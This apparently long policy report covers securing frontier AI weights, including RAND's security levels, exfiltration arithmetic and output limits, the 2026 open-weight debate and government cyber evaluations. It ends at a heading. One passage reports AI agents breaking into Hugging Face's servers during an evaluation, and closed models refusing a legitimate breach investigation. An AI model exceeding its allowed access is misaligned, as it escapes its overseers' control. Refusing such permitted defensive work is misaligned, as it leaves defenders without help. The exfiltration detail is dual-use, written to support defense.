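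The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not get a copy of its weights. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 or so partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If Anthropic had given every partner the weights, the same incident could have put Mythos on file-sharing networks permanently.

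### What takedown notices can do

After a leak, the owner usually sends copyright complaints to the websites that host copies. Complaints work best when there are few copies and the websites want to avoid lawsuits. GitHub's removal of one copy of LLaMA made the model slightly harder to find. But BitTorrent has no single operator that could act on a complaint.

Leaked files can spread faster than takedown requests can remove them, as happened with Claude Code's source code. The Decoder reported that people had cloned the code more than 8,000 times on GitHub despite mass takedowns, and Futurism reports that Anthropic's request covered more than 8,000 copies. CPO Magazine concluded that the code was now essentially available to anyone. A leaked frontier model might spread more slowly, because its weights are much larger than source code and harder to store and pass on. LLaMA, however, was small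 enough to spread almost as easily as code. At two bytes per parameter, its largest version takes up 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in about three hours, so the first downloads could have finished before Meta's lawyers had written a complaint.

People also alter the copies, so a website that searches for exact copies of the original will miss the altered ones. Users on Hugging Face said within days that people had already converted miqu back to a higher-precision format several times. Converting the file doesn't restore the lost digits, but it produces a different file that others can train further.

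A takedown campaign mainly deters people who care about the law. A company with lawyers and customers has good reason to avoid a leaked model, and this protects the owner's sales. But a criminal group or an intelligence agency can keep its copy, and these are the people the developer should worry about most if the model is dangerous to release.

### How long it takes to copy a trillion numbers

The size of the weights gives a defender some time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

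A thief who can copy the file at full speed can therefore finish overnight, before anyone checks the logs. If the thief has to copy it slowly to avoid attention, the security team has a week or more to notice. RAND suggests going much further by limiting how much data can leave the server that holds the weights. In its example, researchers can send the server any code, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour.

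Compression makes the thief's task easier. RAND warns that models still perform reasonably well with only four bits (half a byte) per weight, so a thief may need to copy only half of the terabyte. Many large models also consist of separate parts, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
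|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| Four bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 36 years |

Compression cuts every time in the table to an eighth, which matters a lot at 10 megabits a second but hardly at all at 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, in case someone finds a better way to compress it. The limit would also have to be stricter if much smaller models became dangerous.

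The limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy out a terabyte. But an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months, and could copy out the useful tenth of the model in two months. That is still slow enough for a competent security team to notice, but the team would have far less time than 285 years.

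A server that answers customers can't work under such limits. Suppose a provider's customers receive 100 billion tokens of answers a day. At about four bytes per token, that is 400 gigabytes, so the provider sends out as much data as a one-terabyte model every two and a half days. A thief could hide the weights in that traffic if the only alarm were for large volumes. RAND therefore recommends that these servers accept only text and return only the model's output, and that monitoring systems look for unusual traffic, including large amounts of output that people can't read.

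RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work. Others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper staff. On the arithmetic, the first group has the stronger case while a model is still in research, because people there can usually work with short results. Its case is weaker for a public service, or against a thief who can carry a storage device out of the building.

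### RAND's five levels of security

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 methods of attack, from deceiving an employee to breaking into a data centre by force, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for the five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each of which should stop the corresponding class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

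| Level | Should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Commercial security products, a second login step, encrypted weights, a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Most moderate efforts by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, outside security tests, staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, restricted ways of using the weights, two people's approval for sensitive changes |
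| SL4 | Most standard operations by state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights during use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from all outside networks except where customers use the model, supervised access for everyone, suppliers of extreme reliability |

SL2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A company could follow all of the software industry's usual good practices and still lose its weights to one disgruntled employee.

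SL3 deals with this mainly by giving fewer people access to the file. RAND's example allows 100 people to run code on the weights through a server with limited output, 50 to work on them directly in an isolated room, and 20 to make copies. The isolated room has no network connection, and nobody may take electronic devices in or out. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

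The upper levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.3² = 9% with two layers, 0.3⁴ = 0.8% with four and 0.3⁸ = 0.007% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If the same administrator maintains all eight, an attacker who bribes that person may need to defeat only one.

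Strong security in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a researcher forgets a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy instead of a well-guarded one. RAND therefore lists consolidating all copies in a few monitored systems among its most urgent recommendations.

RAND's security levels are informed opinion, because nobody has tested them by having each class of attacker try to steal a frontier model. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels, with some thinking SL3 would be enough against any attacker and others saying no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

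RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its estimates are too low for states. States keep most of their operations secret, and they reuse methods they have already paid for. A newly discovered software flaw might cost $500,000 to buy, but an agency that already has it can use it against one more company for much less. RAND also assumes that the attacker is foreign. Protecting the weights from a company's own government is much harder, because that government can use its legal powers and enter the building.

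### How far developers have got

In 2024 RAND found that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented its most urgent recommendations, which included reducing the number of people with access, guarding against insiders and hiring outside specialists to imitate serious attackers. Companies could carry out most of these within about a year if they prioritized them. But RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take around five years.

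*Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a later estimate. The speaker thought most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. He stressed that this was his own estimate and that the companies don't state their levels publicly. If he is right, most laboratories could keep out an individual professional hacker but could not reliably stop a criminal group or a dishonest employee, and had little chance of stopping a determined state.

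In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated weight security "Medium" for technological readiness, meaning it still needed significant effort to work in practice. They rated chip tracking and limits on publishing models "High". Barnett and colleagues favour tighter control of AI, and they did not base these ratings on an inspection of any company's systems.

Outsiders can't easily assess how well a company protects its weights, because publishing every detail of its defences would help attackers. RAND accepts that some of this information has to stay inside the company. Without it, the public can learn very little from a company's assurance that its security is adequate. An independent inspector could solve much of this problem by examining the systems in private and publishing only the security level reached, provided the levels were specific enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict.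 RAND insists that its own levels are not yet such a standard. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

Engineers have also made progress on the hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a building designed solely for running a model. The design divides the system into separate zones connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended. The study concludes that such centres could be built today from proven technology.

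This is consistent with RAND's pessimism in 2024, because the design gives up much of what makes a hosted model convenient. The centre has limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people may enter. The study recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects. A company that updates its model every few weeks and serves millions of customers would find it very hard to use.

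### What stronger security costs

Researchers would notice the restrictions first. RAND acknowledges that many existing practices, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying how they reason internally, don't meet SL3 because they need full access to the weights. The restrictions would therefore slow safety research as well as product development. At SL3, staff may also have to wait for a security review before taking any sensitive action.

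At the higher levels, SL4 requires the company to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Under SL5, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so customers might have to go without the service for longer. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, both on how much they would help and how much they would harm a company's productivity and culture.

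SL3 would also reduce the number of partners who could work with the model. It forbids outside services from holding the weights and calls for any supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, which small suppliers may not be able to afford. A hospital or government department that wants to run the model on its own computers would need comparable protection, or it would become the easiest place to steal the weights from. Customers who can use an API lose much less. Mistral's early customers, for example, could have tested miqu through an API without receiving the file, unless they needed to keep their data in-house.

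A company pays the full cost of tightening its security, while its competitors may not tighten theirs. If its weights are stolen, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. These incentives help explain why, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI laboratories want better protection but try not to slow development. RAND doubted that companies would develop the strongest measures without outside encouragement.

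Few models justify the expense of SL4 or SL5. RAND advises companies to consider how dangerous a model is and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that is at least as good, keeping the company's model in an isolated data centre would protect its investment but would not restrict access to the capability.

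## Deciding whether to publish weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal. It can't take the file back, so it has to judge the danger before release, by testing a model that other people will later alter. Whether to publish weights became a political dispute in the United States in 2026, after Chinese companies published models that were nearly as capable as the best American ones.

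### What to test, and against whom

Before a release, developers mainly test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three testing methods. In an automated assessment, the model works through a fixed set of tasks and a program scores the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the testers compare their results.

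How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on whom the testers have in mind. A model that explains basic laboratory technique may help a beginner a great deal and a trained virologist not at all. Zhang complains that developers often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes describing each possible attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND ranks attackers in five classes by what they could steal. A well-protected company can expect to keep the weaker classes out, but anyone can download a published model without breaking in, so its developer has to consider all five.

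David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that hosts its model can release it despite such doubts and tighten the safeguards later, but it cannot do so for copies of weights it has already published.

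Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so testing the model as published shows only how it behaves without modifications. Users can also make the model more capable by training it further in one subject or connecting it to better tools, and they may do this years after the release. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore needs to make the same kinds of changes itself to find out how dangerous a skilled, malicious user could make the model.

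### Comparing a model with what people already have

A dangerous model may add little risk if similar ones are already available. Many analyses therefore estimate marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing tools. Zhang takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. With search engines and existing open-weight models, 40 succeed. With the new model, 45 would, so the marginal risk is five more successful attacks. But if the developer compares its model with search engines alone, with which only ten people would succeed, the marginal risk rises to 35. The developer can make the same model look more or less dangerous by choosing what to compare it with, and Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

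Publishing a model's weights can add risk even if a closed model of the same ability is already on sale. The closed model comes with filters, monitoring and a company that can ban people, so it is less useful to a criminal. The argument that publishing adds no risk is much stronger when a comparable open-weight model is already available.

Small marginal risks can also add up over successive releases. If each of eight successive models enables five more successful attacks than the last, the total rises from 40 to 80, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model made only a small difference. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but someone also has to track the total risk across releases.

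### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared it with other open and closed models.

Zhang reports results from a biology test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory rather than from a textbook. Gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

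OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities of open models, but published it anyway. The decision is defensible in terms of marginal risk, since people could already download two models with similar scores. The scores themselves are more worrying, because several free models came close to experts on questions meant to capture practical skill. However, a written test can't show whether a beginner using such a model could do the laboratory work.

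The scores are also so close together that the test may no longer separate the models well. If every good model scores just below the experts, a 1.2-point difference is weak evidence of which one would help an attacker more. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, its method was more demanding than testing the model as released, and other developers can follow its example.

### What government institutes found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

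Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and published its results on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but lagged behind the leading American models.

CAISI's main cyber test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and scores points for every stage it reaches. A second test uses capture-the-flag problems, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

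| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Published | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

These scores overstate the closed models' lead for an ordinary user. CAISI tested those models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have filters that block much of this work. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated criminal purpose. For someone without special approval, a weaker model that helps with such tasks may be more useful than a stronger one that blocks them.

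The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with ten years' experience. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, at every level. GLM-5.2 did less well in a simulated attack on a company network, in which a model must plan and carry out 32 steps in sequence. UK AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled at around step 11, which was as far as Claude Opus 4.5 got.

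The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had begun offering the model to users on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
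| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws (of 41) exploited to run any code the attacker chose | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be a harder target. The model's safeguards did not prevent any of this work.

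Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at both tests, so a developer that used GLM-5.2 as its baseline would have had to conclude that publishing Kimi K3 carried some marginal risk. Kimi K3 still looked weak compared with the American models. Moonshot published the weights, according to TechInformed.

None of the government assessments went as far as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. CAISI did not test versions with the built-in refusals removed, and UK AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had made no special effort to get their best performance. Further training in hacking might have raised the scores, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

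### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

If users can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer might do better to stop the model learning dangerous material. Models acquire most of their knowledge from a huge collection of text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer can filter out documents about, say, making pathogens more dangerous, and train the model on the rest. If an attacker then removes the refusals, the model still can't answer questions about that topic. To restore the ability, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

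*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews experiments with filtering training data. Two groups of researchers significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One group's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also deleted many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers, however, found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they filtered, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

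The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests, since a model can pick these up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A model that had never seen a description of a software flaw would be bad at both finding and repairing flaws. Filtering is therefore least promising for hacking, which is the capability Anthropic and OpenAI were trying hardest to restrict in 2026.

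Filtering training data also has practical drawbacks. The filter has to recognise dangerous text in many languages, and the developer may not learn that it failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. Models can combine harmless documents to infer things that no single document states. And filtering affects only what a model learns in training, so a model that can search the web can still read what the developer left out, though it may understand less of it than a model trained on the subject.

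Researchers are also trying to build models that resist further training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so these methods can at most make removing safeguards expensive. That would still help against a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars, but much less against a government. In July 2026 Anthropic mentioned promising research with the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, but did not claim to have solved the problem.

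A developer that doubts its safeguards can publish in stages, first offering the model through an API and watching what people do with it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but the API stage lasted only eleven days. A developer can also share the weights with selected researchers first, although LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of such a release.

### Why one developer's restraint doesn't settle the matter

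Suppose five companies can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten companies it is 11%. The least cautious company in effect decides for everyone, even if most of the others are careful.

Real companies also watch each other. Once one has published its weights, releasing a second, similar model adds almost no risk, while a company that holds back loses users to its rival. A company that expects this may decide to publish first.

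*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding which models were safe to publish. After very little testing, one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, had its own safety framework but published no assessment of Llama 4 against it. Rules also differed by jurisdiction. The European Union's voluntary code advised developers to test models before release, China's 2023 rules dealt mostly with content control and users' rights, and the United States had no binding rule on publishing weights. Licences haven't made up for the lack of common rules. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway.

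Restraint by the leading developer still delays the spread of a capability until somebody else matches it and chooses to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the weights of Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench. In July, the best open-weight model that the British and American institutes had tested scored 32%. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could have used the stronger model from the first day.

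### The American dispute of 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed US officials and investors because it performed nearly as well as leading American models at a much lower price. Within days, reports appeared that parts of the Trump administration wanted to restrict Chinese models.

American technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 25 signatories at its launch (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 three days later (PPC Land) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Many of the signatories have a financial interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through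 their cloud services, and many supporters want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because the people he worried about were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and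 would benefit from at least the first two.

In early August the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit their closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the document, which the White House does not plan to publish, explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. The administration had also considered measures against Chinese models, including a trade blacklist and a rule that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted such a model. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

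The government's firmest step so far applies only to its own computers. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and outside services that use its model, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The department feared that sensitive data could reach China. China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the order.

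In November, Trump administration officials were discussing whether to make US companies publicly disclose that they use Chinese models. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, names Airbnb, whose customer service system runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as a company the rule would affect. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. As of 18 November, the US government had not banned private companies from using Chinese open-weight models or restricted American developers from publishing the weights of their own models.

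### The argument against publication

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer that waits can still publish next year, when it knows more. Since tests can't prove that a powerful model is safe, either choice could be a mistake, and it makes sense to wait because the developer can correct that mistake.

Publishing weights also removes the means of noticing misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had a record of it.

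Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children, and the developers can't recall those models. Language models have not yet contributed to a known catastrophe, but the most capable open-weight ones are only months old, so their record is weak evidence of what later models will make possible.

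Opponents of publication also doubt that giving everyone the same tool helps attackers and defenders equally. Zhang observes that an attacker needs only one working method, while a defender has to guard against all of them and can't yet rely on AI tools in the systems that matter most. Amodei thinks the imbalance would be worst in biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, even with the urgency of the Covid-19 programme.

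### The argument for publication

Supporters reply that attackers will get advanced AI anyway, through theft, foreign developers or their own governments, so defenders need models at least as good. Microsoft and the other signatories argue that many independent teams will find more flaws, in software and in the models themselves, than a few companies can. Closed models also fail, in ways that outsiders may not be able to detect. If most of the economy depends on three or four of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

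Open weights allow research that an API doesn't. Scientists can look inside the model, alter it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Casper and colleagues say the publication of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. UK AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research, even though it warns that publishing a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk.

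Independence matters to ordinary users as well. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days because of a White House order. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept it. Most countries are even more dependent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. The other countries are unlikely to be able to train a powerful model. They can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws, or send their data abroad.

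Gomes adds that restrictions may reduce visibility more than they reduce risk. People who lose legitimate access to a model may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unofficial copies, where nobody checks anything. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden AI tools.

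His evidence shows that people evade rules, but it concerns chips and office software rather than open-weight models, and it doesn't show how many people obeyed. His argument works well against a ban on using models that are already public. An American company that runs Kimi K3 through an American cloud service leaves records with a firm that investigators can question, and a ban might push the company, or its less scrupulous competitors, to a foreign host. The argument is weaker against a decision not to publish a new model, because someone running a downloaded model at home is already invisible to investigators, and keeping the next model closed can't make that person harder to see.

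### What GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face

In July 2026, a few days before the open letter, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help work out what the agents had done. CBS News reports that the safeguards of models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. Investigators often have to take an intruder's program apart to understand it, and an attacker who wanted to copy it would do the same.

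Hugging Face therefore turned to open-weight models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary opposed to a ban, reports the company's statement that it used GLM-5.2 as part of its defence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credits the model with rescuing the company, a stronger claim than the one in the statement.

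The case shows that the defenders' complaint is real. A company under attack urgently needed help, and the best models refused to give it, but a Chinese model that anyone could download helped. The case also supports the signatories' claim that closed models aren't inherently safe, since the intruders were running on one.

But the case doesn't show that Hugging Face needed an open-weight model. A closed model with looser safeguards for approved defenders might have worked as well or better, and Anthropic and OpenAI had set up programmes to provide one. The failure may be stronger evidence that those programmes reached people too slowly than that publishing weights is valuable. The case also doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse, and it worried CAISI for the same reason. Public examples will also tend to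 favour defenders. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models and signed the July letter, had every reason to describe its success, while a criminal who used GLM-5.2 in the same month would have kept quiet.

To settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more, researchers would need to measure how often each side uses them and how much difference they make. A controlled trial could answer part of this by giving teams of attackers and defenders the same model and measuring which side improves more.

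### Who has to prove what

Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a general ban, and both accept that open models spread the benefits of AI and that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree mainly about when evidence should stop a release. The signatories want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models to be tested before release.

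Developers can't recall published weights, so waiting for evidence of harm, which is reasonable with most products, would mean acting after the model had spread. But a rule that demanded proof of safety would forbid every powerful open model, since no test can supply that proof. A workable rule has to fall between waiting for harm and demanding proof. For example, a developer might have to show that its model, even after determined adversarial training, doesn't let a small group do serious harm that the group couldn't do with existing tools. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, in which developers open a model further as they gather evidence that it is safe.

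Such a rule would not have stopped GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 if it had applied only to American developers. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Agreement on hacking looks harder to reach, because governments use the same capabilities for espionage.

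## Checking who rents computing power

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and most people who need powerful chips rent them. The company that rents them out may therefore be the only one able to check who is running an open-weight model. In November 2026 the US government extended its export controls to some of these rentals. The new rule covers only rentals of roughly 750 or more high-end chips, but eight are enough to run a very large model.

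### What a supplier of chips can see

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own large data centres and rent out their chips by the hour. Smaller companies specialise in renting out AI chips. Resellers lease capacity in bulk and rent it to their own customers, and online marketplaces let the owners of a few machines rent them to strangers. Customers range from those who negotiate contracts for thousands of chips over several years to those who enter a card number and get a server within minutes.

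Companies that rent out computing power know the name on each account, how the customer pays, where they log in from, and how many chips they use and for how long. They can also measure electricity use and network traffic. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider could use such records to recognise large training runs without reading the customer's data. In training, hundreds or thousands of chips exchange results almost constantly for weeks, whereas a model that answers questions can run on a single server, and its load rises and falls with demand.

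The supplier normally can't see what a customer asks the model. Someone who rents a bare server installs their own software and can encrypt the data, and the contract usually forbids the supplier from looking at it. Companies that host a ready-made model can see requests more easily, because the requests pass through their own software.

Resellers can hide who is using the chips, much as transfer stations hide who is using a model. If the reseller asks only for a working payment card, a careful check by the data centre adds little.

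### What it takes to run a large model

Memory is usually the main constraint. A model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights sit in memory that the chips can read very quickly. One trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes. The model also needs working memory for the conversation, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

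Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes. A model that takes up 500 gigabytes fits on that server and leaves 140 gigabytes for the conversation. A server with eight of the later H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the same model at twice the precision, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes.

When DeepSeek calculated the cost of training its V3 model in December 2024, it assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs $384 a day, so an individual hacker with RAND's class 2 budget of $10,000 could rent one for 26 days. Rents vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, but even at three times DeepSeek's figure, the hacker could rent the server for almost nine days.

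People can run smaller models on hardware they own:

| Parameters | Weights at four bits | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | Two gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One H100 |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | A server with eight H100s |

Someone who can tolerate slow answers can also keep a large model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on graphics chips. Checks on rentals don't cover people who run models at home or intruders who run them on hijacked servers.

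### The first proposals for customer checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out chips check their customers as banks do. The companies would verify any customer who used more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report to the government. The government would set this threshold so that the scheme covered only developers of frontier models, and would adjust the threshold as technology changed.

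*Governing Through the Cloud* extended the idea, suggesting that besides verifying customers and keeping records, providers could protect the models on their servers and cut off customers who broke the law. Both proposals were mainly about training, which takes so many chips that a developer can hardly avoid notice.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check had no minimum rental size, so in principle it could have covered someone renting a single server. Providers would have had to ask every customer, because they can't otherwise tell which ones are foreign. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

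The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that same month, was much broader. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also required one to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

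### How renting became a way around the chip controls

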